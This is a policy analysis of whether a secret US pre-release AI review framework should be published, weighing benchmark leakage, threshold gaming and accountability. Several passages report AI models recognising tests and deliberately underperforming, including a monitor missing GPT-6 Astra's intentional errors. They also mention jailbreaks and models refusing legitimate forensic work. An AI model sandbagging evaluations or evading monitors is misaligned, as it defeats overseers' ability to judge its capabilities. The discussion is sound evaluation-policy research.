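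The weakest assumption is that review makes a restriction much less likely. Anthropic let the government test Fable 5 before launch and still had to withdraw it. With these figures, review must cut the chance of a restriction by at least four percentage points to be worthwhile for the large developer, even if its model is certainly above the threshold. One case cannot show whether the actual reduction is larger or smaller than that. The assumption that officials would restrict only models above the threshold is also doubtful, since the government had not yet set a threshold in June.

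Developers may have other reasons to submit a model for review. Levi and colleagues warn that companies that don't take part may find it harder to win government contracts, get early access to federal cybersecurity resources or become trusted partners. Both they and *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, a client memo from another law firm, McDermott, warn that the procedure could become a standard of care. Someone harmed by an unreviewed model could then argue in court that a careful developer would have had it reviewed. Most of these benefits are worth more to a large company with federal customers than to a startup without any, so they would probably widen the gap between the two.

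### What companies have disclosed

In the week the order was signed, OpenAI said it would comply, Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*. Since then, companies have disclosed little about how they comply.

Google's July statement about the government's early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber is one of the plainest of its kind, though it came before the framework was finished. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary by the analyst firm Futurum Group, reports that Google offered Flash Cyber only to vetted defenders instead of putting it on general sale. It treats this as Google's own decision and notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had independently decided the same about their most capable hacking models. Limited availability is therefore poor evidence that officials asked for the restriction.

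The safety overview that OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra does not mention US government review. This is surprising for a model that OpenAI rated Critical for hacking, particularly as the system card credits the British institute by name and describes its findings. OpenAI may have launched Astra without a review, or the government may have reviewed it on terms that barred OpenAI from saying so. OpenAI may also have decided that customers did not need to know.

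The dates don't show whether officials tested Astra before its release. Officials showed companies the finished framework on 4 August, and Astra came out exactly 30 days later. A full period of government access would have fitted only if it had begun on the day of the briefing and OpenAI had skipped the partner stage. A shorter review would have fitted easily, and OpenAI already had a separate testing agreement with CAISI. In June, OpenAI had told customers about the government's role because it affected who could use GPT-5.6. If officials tested Astra, they may not have asked for anything that customers would notice.

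It is not publicly known whether the autumn's other major models went through the framework. These include OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Google's Gemini 4 and Meta's Muse Wonder. A late launch or a long partner stage would not prove that any of them did, because developers also hold models back for their own safety reasons. For example, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale in April, two months before the order.

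Anthropic has disclosed more about the risk of government action in its prospectus, the document a company gives investors before it first sells shares to the public. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Anthropic recounts the June export restrictions in the prospectus and warns that similar actions could follow. The company says it could suffer "significant reputational harm" among customers, partners and investors even if the government lifts such a restriction. This supports the assumption that a restriction costs a company more than the sales lost while it lasts.

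Investors can sue a company over a risk its prospectus left out, so companies have good reason to list every risk they can think of. The warning is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic expects another restriction, but its description of the causes is more informative. The prospectus also mentions that the president told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, and that the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk. It warns of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over the company's position on AI safety, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. A developer can lower the risk from a model's abilities by having the model tested, but testing would do much less about officials' dislike of the company.

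## What is the case for keeping the criteria confidential?

The US government gave its fullest reasons for secrecy on 30 October 2026, in a letter to Protect Democracy, the nonprofit that had sued to obtain the framework. Before that, the public had little more than an anonymous official's remark in August that the administration did not have to broadcast every unclassified document. Fortune (2026) could not establish at the time whether the White House was protecting national security, avoiding input from outside experts or acting for some other reason.

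ONCD wrote the letter for itself and three other agencies. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a report by a small AI news site, describes the letter and its attached list of records. ONCD had found 30 records and released none. One is a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. ONCD withheld it, citing national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the privacy of advice inside the executive branch. Another 28 records, mostly emails, told AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model. ONCD cited the first two grounds for those as well, but replaced the third with business confidentiality because the partners came from customer lists that companies had submitted in confidence.

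ONCD asserted that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" but did not publicly explain how. The national security exemption applies only to classified information, yet the official described the framework as unclassified. Someone may have classified the document after August, or the official may have been imprecise. If it was already classified on 4 August, White House staff should not have shown it to company employees without clearances. Most of the detailed arguments for confidentiality come from outside analysts, journalists and AI researchers, some of whom oppose the secrecy overall.

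### Attackers could learn from the tests

Campus Technology said some secrecy might be unavoidable, because detailed tests of offensive hacking could give malicious actors "a roadmap for evaluating or improving their own systems". The danger is greater than "roadmap" suggests, because a good test of advanced hacking is also good material for training a hacking model. A hacking test needs a target, a task and an automatic way to check whether the model succeeded. A developer can use these to train a model by letting it attempt the task thousands of times and reinforcing whatever worked. Publication would do the most harm if the NSA had built its tests around real flaws that software makers had not yet fixed.

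Publishing the tests would also reveal what the government checks for. If they covered office networks thoroughly but left out the equipment that runs a water plant, a foreign intelligence service would learn of that gap. In *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, a pair of essays from the Council on Foreign Relations, Matthew Ferren describes the order as an attempt to give defenders a head start and delay adversaries. Publication would shorten that head start.

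Londoño (2026) criticizes the secrecy in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, but agrees that officials should withhold anything that would help someone carry out an AI-powered cyberattack. He thinks they can do this with targeted restrictions, and he sees no justification for hiding the definitions of "covered model" and "state of the art".

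Adversaries also depend less on American tests than the case for confidentiality implies. Ferren notes that Google's threat intelligence team has documented state-aligned groups using frontier models to automate attacks, and that researchers have reproduced Mythos-style reasoning about vulnerabilities with open-weight models. Publishing an easy test would give such groups very little, though the hardest tests would still be valuable to them because few people can write such tests.

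The argument is much weaker for the threshold. Knowing the passing score would barely help an attacker who has not seen the test, though foreign governments could learn from it roughly how much hacking ability worries US officials. For the framework, the argument justifies hiding at most a few details that could help someone steal a model, such as where officials store its parameters and who can log in.

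Whether to publish the names of trusted partners is harder to decide. A public list would help someone who wanted to steal access to a covered model find the partner with the weakest defences. Anthropic did name its Project Glasswing launch partners in April, but those were companies like Apple and JPMorganChase, which can defend themselves better than a rural hospital can.

Publishing test results can be dangerous for a limited time. If officials find during a review that a model can break into a widely used program, they need to keep the flaw secret until the program's maker has issued a fix and users have installed it. This could take months or longer because, as Ferren points out, consistent patching is still an unsolved problem, particularly for school districts and water treatment plants. That is a good reason to delay publishing the flaw, but not to keep every score secret permanently.

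### Test questions can leak

AI researchers make a different argument for confidentiality, which is that models may see published tests during training. This would apply even if no adversary read the tests. Google DeepMind's *Building trust in proprietary model benchmarks using cryptographically secure environments* (2026) compares a model that has already seen the test questions to a student who peeked at an exam. This problem, usually called benchmark contamination, can happen by accident because developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, including published tests and discussions of the answers.

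Liang, Garg and Moghaddam looked for signs of this in *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025). SWE-bench Verified is a public benchmark in which models fix real bugs reported in open-source software. The researchers gave models a bug report without the code and asked which file contained the bug. The best result was 76% on SWE-bench Verified but 53% on projects outside the benchmark. Without the code, a model has little to rely on except memory, so the gap suggests that some models remembered the benchmark or the projects in it.

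*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng et al., 2025) also suggests that models can score higher on questions that are public. Its coding tasks come partly from public code and partly from code bought from startups, which models were unlikely to have seen. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved about 23% of the 731 public tasks and about 15% of the 276 private ones, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 solved about 23% and 18%. The private tasks may have been harder, so earlier exposure to the public code may not explain the whole gap. But both models would have exceeded a 20% threshold on the public tasks, and neither would have on the private ones.

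These studies support secrecy only indirectly, because developers want high scores on a programming benchmark but may want low scores on a test that triggers government review. If test questions got into the training data by accident, a model would look better at hacking than it is, and the government would review some models unnecessarily. It is more worrying that a developer who knew the questions could train a model to fail them while leaving its wider abilities intact. That is a better reason to keep the questions secret, though neither study tested for it.

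In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026), a former White House science official, calls for safety benchmarks that are "public and interpretable". He cites recent mathematical results by an OpenAI system, which came with proofs that anyone could check. But knowing a theorem in advance doesn't make a proof of it less valid, whereas a test score is less informative if the model has practised on the questions.

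CAISI's reports on Chinese models show that an agency can publish scores and still keep its test questions confidential. CAISI has evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek on 19 benchmarks, some public and some that it had built privately with universities and other agencies. According to NIST, the published evaluation compared them with four American models. The Center for a New American Security (2026) counts five CAISI reports on Chinese models since January 2025. CAISI had less reason to protect those developers' secrets than it would with an American company that had volunteered a model.

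Test questions also need not stay secret forever. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) proposes sealed tests whose organisers keep replacing the questions and disclose them after a delay. The government could publish a retired hacking test once it was too easy to help an attacker. The drawback is the cost of replacements. Good tests of hacking ability are becoming too expensive to build as testers use more computing power, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

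Classification alone may not keep the questions from the companies under review. If officials send questions to a model on the developer's servers, the developer may be able to record them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods are particularly poor at protecting the evaluator's privacy. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a trial in which a cryptographically protected environment kept outsiders' questions from being used to prepare its model for the test. The government could also run a copy of the model on its machines, but it would then have to protect the model's parameters. Nobody outside the process knows which arrangement the framework uses, so outsiders cannot judge how well it protects the questions from developers.

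### Models can recognise a test

A model that detects it is being tested might hide what it can do. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked which came from tests and which from ordinary use. Given one random transcript of each kind, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

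Drew reports in *AI Evaluators Struggle with Models That Know When They're Being Tested* that newer models are better at recognising when they are being tested, but that researchers are starting to make progress on the problem. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the testing organisation METR, told Axios that models have also begun to cheat more in evaluations. In OpenAI's experiment with GPT-6 Astra, a monitor missed most of the model's deliberate errors when the model was told to avoid detection. Officials therefore could not count on catching a model that underperformed deliberately.

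The government has a reason to keep descriptions of its tests out of training data. For example, a model that had read that the NSA uses a particular simulated network could recognise that network during a review. The same reasoning could even apply to the framework, since a model that knew the procedure might infer from its surroundings that officials were examining it.

Secrecy only prevents a model from recognizing a test from memory. A model can also notice that a task looks artificial, for example because a supposed company network has no employees using it, so testers have to make the tests more realistic. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends keeping models' reasoning readable, giving independent evaluators proper access and strengthening safeguards after release. Secret tests are not among its main recommendations,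 and giving independent evaluators greater access would probably require the government to share more. Future models can already learn from the order and the news coverage of it that officials may test them under the framework shortly before release.

### Developers could stop just below the threshold

If developers knew the exact threshold, they could aim for a model that scored slightly below it. No US official seems to have made this argument publicly about AI, though the Federal Reserve has made a similar one about its stress tests of banks. Companies do respond to legal thresholds in other fields. Many French labour rules begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees, and *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found an unusually large number of firms just below that size and a sharp drop above it.

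A developer has less control over a model's hacking ability than an employer has over its headcount. Customers pay for models that understand code, and a model that understands code well can usually find flaws in it. Ferren expects it to be difficult to build a model that is "incapable of malicious hacking" and still sells. If a developer did weaken its model's hacking ability to avoid review, the public would arguably be safer. The problem is when the developer lowers only the measured score, or releases a model just below the threshold and improves it afterwards.

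A secret threshold discourages this because the developer cannot tell how close its model is to it. In the earlier worked example, the large developer submitted a model even when it was probably not covered, while the small one submitted only if it was fairly sure the model was covered. Officials would therefore see many of the large developers' models that fall just below the threshold, including some that would soon pass it. But secrecy may also discourage small developers from submitting models.

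Developers can also infer more about the criteria as they receive more determinations. Suppose the NSA's director determines that a model scoring 60 on a developer's own test is not covered and that one scoring 70 is. The developer then knows that the threshold lies roughly between those scores, and a determination on a model scoring 65 would halve the range. The developer's test will not match the government's exactly, and the agencies can move the threshold, but a company that submits several models a year will still learn far more than a newcomer. Outsiders will not be able to tell how precisely it knows the threshold.

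A developer can also avoid review altogether by never releasing its best model, and keeping the threshold secret does not prevent this. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, calls undisclosed internal models a "loophole in government testing". *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, by Rosen and O'Brien, quotes IAPS researchers who wanted the NSA to include such models in its benchmarking, regardless of the developer's plans for them.

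The government can reasonably hide the exact threshold if it fears that companies would game it. That fear does not explain why the whole framework must be secret, unless the framework reveals the threshold. Axios reports that the framework leaves its key terms undefined, so publishing it would not give anyone a precise score to stay under.

### Companies may share more in private

In the Council on Foreign Relations' assessment, Vinh Nguyen writes that the government depends on developers' goodwill because it "cannot assess what it cannot see", and only the labs can see what their newest models can do. He thinks the voluntary procedure will work only if both sides treat access as genuine collaboration. He does not argue for keeping the criteria confidential, but his point supports a strong case for protecting what companies share.

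A developer that submits an unreleased model risks exposing its launch plans, its customers and the weaknesses of its safeguards. If a poor result might reach a competitor or a newspaper, the developer has reason to submit a more heavily restricted version, or to offer a week instead of the full 30 days. The order addresses this by requiring protection for confidential information and intellectual property. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, ONCD made the same argument when it raised concerns about customer lists. The 2015 law that ONCD cited also protects companies that share information about cyber threats.

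This is a convincing reason to keep submissions confidential, and often the detailed results too. It is a weaker reason to keep the rules confidential, because a company deciding whether to hand over its most valuable product wants to read the terms first, and may need to show them to its lawyers, directors and insurers. Semafor reported in August that companies were worried about the opposite effect, that firms that had not seen the framework would decline to take part. Officials could reply that private terms let them make concessions to one developer without offering the same to everyone. That might bring in a reluctant company, but the others would not know whether they were getting a fair deal.

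Officials and companies may also criticise a draft more openly if they know their comments will not be made public. This could justify withholding the edits that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google submitted in July. It is a weaker reason for withholding the finished text, because publishing that text would not make the draft's critics easier to identify.

### Unpublished rules can change quickly

Models improve every few months, and officials have never run a review like this. Nguyen warns that unless the government can keep up, it will assess "yesterday's models against yesterday's threats". A Semafor column compares AI with the aircraft of the 1920s, which became safe only after decades of regulation and engineering. The columnist suspects that the government does not yet have much of a method to hide. On this view, the review is mainly meant to give officials a head start on new hacking abilities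 and defences, which they would want to keep private anyway.

These points could support a case for an unpublished framework. Once officials have published a rule, they may hesitate to admit that it was wrong, and every change gives lobbyists and journalists something to fight over. Officials who are still learning might revise a private document more honestly. Nguyen and the Semafor columnist do not argue for an unpublished framework, however, and the columnist concedes that keeping the whole process secret does not inspire confidence.

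The framework can be revised quickly because it is voluntary, not because it is confidential, which weakens this case. The agencies probably do not have to ask for public comments on it, so they could post a new version on the day they finished it. The text ONCD withheld is only seven pages long. Private revisions may take longer to reach everyone, because officials have to contact each company. A developer that saw the framework on 4 August and missed a later call could plan a release around a rule that no longer applied.

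The classified tests need frequent changes, which the agencies can make without announcing them. They could still do so if the framework were published, as long as it described the procedure and left out the test questions.

### The best-placed companies already know the framework

*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) objects to keeping the criteria confidential: "The companies that have read them are the big ones." This objection weakens some arguments for confidentiality more than others. Officials who want to keep information from foreign intelligence services can sensibly show it to a few American companies, though every additional reader increases the risk of a leak. But if officials want to stop developers from gaming the criteria, it makes little sense to show them to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which edited a draft and build the models most likely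 to be covered.

The companies that attended the briefing did not necessarily receive the test questions or the threshold. Agencies can share some assessments with developers, but no public evidence shows that any company has seen the questions. Keeping the questions from all developers would answer the objection for the questions but not for the framework, because the companies with the strongest motive to find loopholes in the framework have already had the chance to look for them.

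Private access to a test can distort its results. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models there before releasing Llama 4, and that a few favored developers could withhold scores they did not like. The leaderboard's operators disputed parts of the analysis. Outside researchers could debate the findings because they had rankings and voting data to study. But because the framework is unpublished, they cannot even find out how many versions of a model a developer may submit before the NSA's director makes a determination.

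## What is the case for publishing the criteria?

On 9 September 2026, 28 organisations wrote to President Trump asking him to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy nonprofit that wants stronger federal oversight, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, led the letter. Public Citizen, Common Cause and the Center for American Progress signed it. So did Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, and the R Street Institute, whose Adam Thierer had called the arrangement de facto licensing. Gold (2026) first reported the letter in Semafor, in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*.

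Calling the letter's 28 signatories "left-right" slightly overstates the balance, because only a few are conservative or libertarian. Those few matter because they usually oppose new technology regulation. They could sign alongside Public Citizen because the letter asks for disclosure and takes no position on how strict the rules should be. None of the leading AI developers signed.

The signatories concede that there "may be legitimate reasons to withhold some portions" for confidentiality or national security, but claim that the government has a duty to disclose the framework's "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details". The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (2026) criticizes the coalition for not engaging with the security case, which is mostly fair. The concession is half a sentence long and does not specify which portions could be withheld.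 "Standards" could include the threshold, which is classified, and "operational details" could include where officials store a model. The request is reasonable if it means publishing the seven-page framework without a few security details, but some of its wording is broader.

### Judging a power by its rules

The letter's main argument is about accountability. The government sees a powerful technology first, and the signatories believe this lets it "deny or restrict access for the general public". If so, voters need to read the rules to judge whether officials are using that power well.

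However, the order does not give officials that power, and the restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 came before the framework existed. Even with the full text today, the public would still not know why Commerce acted on 12 June.

In August, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration with questions that more directly addressed the power that worries the coalition. They asked what criteria officials use to impose, narrow or lift a restriction. They also asked how officials tell an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates unacceptable risk, which Anthropic and the administration had disagreed about in June. Their other questions were how a company can present technical evidence and appeal, and what records officials keep when they privately ask a developer to change a model. Answers to these questions would do more for accountability than the framework alone.

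The order makes the process voluntary, so one argument against publishing is that it binds nobody and the public has no special claim to its text. That argument became less convincing in July, when the head of the export control bureau told Congress that companies thinking of ignoring the process knew what tools he had. A voluntary process can also include promises to the public, such as a limit on what the NSA may do with a model it receives for testing. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute raised a related worry, saying "we wouldn't know" if companies were building harmful capabilities and governments were using them.

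Chris McGuire, who studies China and emerging technologies at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the decision not to publish "baffling". He objected to "secret, voluntary rules to regulate the most important tech in the world", as Forlini reported. Those are two complaints with different remedies. Publication would end the secrecy but leave the rules voluntary, while Congress could make the rules binding and still keep parts of them secret. The R Street Institute wants the rules published but would oppose making them binding.

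The fear of favoritism is clearest in the choice of trusted partners. In Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner imagines officials giving the Republican National Committee a new model before an election and refusing it to the Democrats. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened. A published rule on who qualifies would make such a choice harder to defend. But nobody could detect such favoritism without the partners' names, which the government has withheld because they come from companies' customer lists. The security reason for withholding the names mostly ends when the model goes on general sale, because a thief then gains little by targeting a partner. Officials could publish them at that point, with the companies' consent.

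Londoño argues that an evaluation should provide a second opinion on a developer's claim that its model is safe. If a hospital's AI system fails, a secret evaluation does not help the hospital find out whether the model was at fault or the hospital set the system up badly. Secrecy also invites suspicion whatever officials decide, because people can see a clearance as a favor or a restriction as revenge. Londoño also asks whether a developer that made a false safety claim would still be liable for the damage if the government had cleared the model.

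Publication might not increase trust, at least at first. If the August leaks are accurate, the framework does not clearly define its key terms, and readers would see how much it leaves to officials' judgment. The public would benefit from knowing this, but it also gives officials a reason unrelated to national security to keep the text private.

Brad Carson, who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, compares the review to bank regulation. Rocco quotes him in *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* as saying that outside auditors need to understand how regulators define violations, and that savers need to know their bank meets strong standards. The comparison supports publishing the rules without requiring officials to publish everything they find at a particular company.

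### Firms that have never read the terms

The coalition also argues that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench them. An uninvited developer cannot tell whether taking part is worthwhile, because it has never read the terms.

Briefing open-source developers is an alternative to publication, and The Next Web suggests it would resolve most of the complaint. Briefings would help the firms that officials have heard of, but they would miss startups that nobody in Washington knows, and they would not give a company's lawyers a text to study. Sending the document to any developer that asked would work better, but the government could then hardly expect it to stay private, so it might as well publish it.

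Defenders of the current arrangement can answer that the burden falls mainly on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which build the models most likely to be covered, and that a company two years behind them loses nothing. This is a good reply while the company stays behind, but once it catches up, the fixed costs of a review weigh more heavily on it than on its rivals, as in the worked example above.

The other reply is that a small firm can ignore the process because it is voluntary. Law firms have warned, however, that courts and federal buyers may come to expect a review. If the government published the framework, a developer could at least read it before deciding whether to take part.

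### Whether exclusion helps open-weight developers

The reported exclusion of open-weight models could help or hurt the companies that make them. These companies avoid the 30 days, the clearances and the negotiation over partners, so they can release a model the day it is ready while closed competitors wait. Nolan reported that some people expected this to help companies trying to catch up with the leaders.

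Others told her that it could hurt them, because customers might prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". A bank's purchasing department, for example, might find it easier to justify buying a model that the NSA had examined. The maker of an open-weight model could not offer that reassurance.

For this to happen, customers would have to know which models the government had reviewed, and mostly they don't. The government publishes no list, and companies have disclosed little about their own reviews. Secrecy about results currently protects open-weight developers from an unflattering comparison. Publishing the rules would not change that, though a list of reviewed models could.

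Government purchasing could create the same problem. NIST has validated cryptographic products since 1995 under a federal program called FIPS 140. Taylor credits the program with building the market for trustworthy cryptographic products, and he wants agencies to buy AI systems in a similar way. If agencies began to ask for proof of a pre-release review, companies excluded from the review would stand to lose government sales.

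There is not much evidence for either effect so far. The senators argue that unpredictable rules push customers towards Chinese models, most of which are open-weight. They note that after Commerce suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the share price of a Chinese lab under American trade restrictions roughly doubled. The lab, which they do not name, was probably Z.ai, which released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 within days of the suspension. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, similarly reports that open-weight models become more attractive as Washington tightens its restrictions.

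Investors had other reasons to buy the shares. According to the same article, GLM-5.2 cost as little as a quarter as much as Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 for similar coding ability. CAISI (2026) judged it "probably the most capable open-weight AI model when it was released". By CAISI's figures, the company's market value had risen about tenfold since it went public in January, so the suspension explains at most part of the increase.

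The senators also cite the break-in at Hugging Face, which had to use a Chinese model to investigate because American ones refused to help with the forensic work. The senators suspect that American developers are overcorrecting in response to a "black-box process". But developers were training models to refuse hacking requests well before the order, so this example mainly shows a drawback of strict safeguards.

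It is too early to say whether the exclusion has helped or hurt American open-weight developers. None of this evidence measures its effect on them, and no published sales figures or customer surveys do either. The June events weakly suggest that buyers care about price and reliable access, but there is no evidence yet that they care about government approval.

### Finding mistakes in the tests

Ibrahim also complained that the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks". This argument is about accuracy, and it would apply even if every official were honest, because people who build a test often miss its flaws.

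In OpenAI's biology test, GPT-6 Astra scored below or above the expert baseline depending on how OpenAI counted refusals. OpenAI published both scores, so readers can argue about the choice. The NSA has to make the same kind of decision when a model refuses a hacking task, but outsiders can't point out a bad choice because the criteria are unpublished.

Taylor, who helped set up the federal testing effort in 2023, answers the objection that publication shows adversaries what to evade. He notes that the algorithms protecting federal computer systems are public, and that NIST chose its newest ones, which are meant to resist quantum computers, in an open competition. The competition supports his case more strongly than he says, because a closed process could easily have missed the flaw in one candidate, SIKE. Two Belgian researchers broke it with an ordinary computer in 2022, after it had survived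 years of expert study and NIST had advanced it to another round.

The comparison with encryption is a good reason to publish scoring rules, testing methods and retired questions, but not the questions in use. Designers build an encryption algorithm to stay secure when everyone knows how it works, and only the key has to be secret. A question in a hacking test is more like the key than the algorithm, because it loses its value once a developer has trained a model on it.

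Taylor accounts for this difference in his own proposal. He wants the Commerce Department's testing centre to add a public tier of evaluations alongside the classified ones, starting with biological defense, child safety and the labelling of synthetic material. Those subjects do not include hacking, so outsiders could not use the public tier to catch mistakes in the classified benchmarks directly, but they could use it to check the government's general approach to testing.

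### The halt to CAISI's reports

The government used to publish some evaluations through CAISI. On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo. The Journal linked the decision to growing concern that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI could still test models and share its findings inside the government.

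Officials had already made CAISI take down one publication, its May announcement of new testing agreements, while the White House was working out the order, according to an anonymous source familiar with the matter in Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). The source's account is direct evidence that the removal was connected to the order.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then but had published only a few, leaving out nearly all its work on American models. Three of the published evaluations covered Chinese models: a group of DeepSeek models in September 2025, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking later that year and DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. The centre's predecessor and its British counterpart had set a precedent for more openness in late 2024, when they reported on a joint pre-release test of an American model. NIST still lists it.

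Businesses could use the reports on Chinese models to learn which models were easy to misuse. The NIST summary of the 2025 evaluation reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Policymakers could use them to follow the race with China. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* relayed CAISI's estimate that the model was about eight months behind the leading American ones. The administration also used the reports to promote American products. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick thanking Trump for a "groundbreaking evaluation".

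An agency that mostly publishes foreign rivals' weaknesses does little to hold its own country's companies to account. CAISI did find flaws in American models, but it reported them privately. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* describes security improvements that the two companies made as a result. Those fixes did not depend on a public report from CAISI, so they are evidence for testing more than for publication.

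Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected to the halt in a 26 June letter to Cairncross and science adviser Michael Kratsios (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He wrote that open findings benefit future researchers and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He also praised the NSA's expertise and wanted the two agencies to work together, so he was not asking for the classified benchmarks to be published.

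Publication has since resumed, at least for Chinese models. CAISI (2026) completed an assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, and the full report came out no earlier than 17 July, the date of a share valuation it includes. On 23 July CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published a joint assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The pause lasted about six weeks and ended before the framework was finished. It is unclear whether Budd's letter played any part in ending it.

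NIST's list of the centre's work now also includes an item on Z.ai's GLM-5.3, advice on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing, and draft guidance on measuring how much AI improves people's abilities, which is open for public comment until 22 February 2027. The list includes no evaluation of an American model since June. The centre could produce one, because its mandate under its new name, CAISSI, covers "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists American as well as foreign systems among those it assesses. As with the framework, though, unclassified results can still stay unpublished.

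*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives an idea of what outsiders could do with more reports like it. It describes tests in which models had to write exploits for 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the best models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. On the simulated corporate network "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

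The two institutes also disclosed reasons to doubt these results. Their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability rested on a single benchmark, the model's hosting arrangements limited the tests they could run, and they had switched off some safeguards on the American models. Critics can use those details to argue that the gap is smaller or larger than it looks, which nobody can do with the classified benchmarks.

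The assessment also weakens the claim that hacking tests are too dangerous to discuss. Nine days before the framework was due, the government published the number of tasks, the scoring milestones and the results of a hacking evaluation. It grouped the leading American models together without naming them in the text. Publishing this was safe partly because Carnegie Mellon University had already made the exploit benchmark public. The NSA's tests are presumably harder and more sensitive, but officials could still describe their methods in this much detail without releasing any questions.

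Public evaluations would also be a check on the companies' claims. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Axios that the leading developers have good reasons to raise alarms about their models but also "economic incentives to trumpet their capabilities". He concluded that the government needs to be able to evaluate the models itself. Customers and investors would benefit from those evaluations only if the government published them.

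The companies that signed Trump's separate, nonbinding safety accord agreed on 3 December to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Semafor reporting cited in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). These auditors may well find problems with the developers' safeguards, but they are less likely to find mistakes in the government's tests unless officials show them those tests.

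### What Congress needs to know

The coalition sent copies of its letter to the leaders of both parties in Congress, which was considering its own rules for frontier models. The signatories argued that lawmakers need full access to the framework while they write those rules. Without it, Congress could define a covered model differently from the NSA, and developers would have to satisfy both definitions. Lawmakers could also repeat a mistake that the agencies had already corrected.

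This is a stronger argument for showing the framework to Congress than for showing it to everyone. Officials could privately give members the text and a classified briefing on the threshold. But legislation also depends on staff, expert witnesses and affected companies, and experts cannot testify usefully about a document they have not read. State legislators do not normally get such briefings. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* noted that the prospect of a patchwork of state AI laws was adding to the pressure on Congress to act, and the states are writing those laws without having seen the federal procedure.

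Defenders of secrecy could reply that a short, voluntary document that may soon change is a poor model for a statute, and that Congress can legislate without it. Some members are already doing so. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI because the work there "can be seen and questioned". She can hold that view without reading the framework, but she would need to read it to work out which parts of the existing procedure her bill should keep.

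Lawmakers would probably learn more from how officials have applied their powers than from the procedure. Conner wants Congress to consider letting the president restrict a dangerous model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review. To set a sensible time limit on that power, Congress would need to know how long officials took to assess the Fable 5 jailbreak and what evidence persuaded them to lift the controls after 18 days. The framework was written a month later and is unlikely to contain either answer.

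## How do other government reviews divide the public from the secret?

American agencies often judge companies using information that they cannot fully publish. Reviews that have to guard against gaming, espionage or hacking are a better guide for AI than drug approval, vehicle safety and environmental permitting. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* contrasts the order with those three, which all combine published criteria, public comment and records that outsiders can eventually check. They make openness look easier than it is, because publishing the instructions for a crash test does not help anyone attack a car.

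| Review | What the public can read | What stays confidential | How a company gets guidance beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
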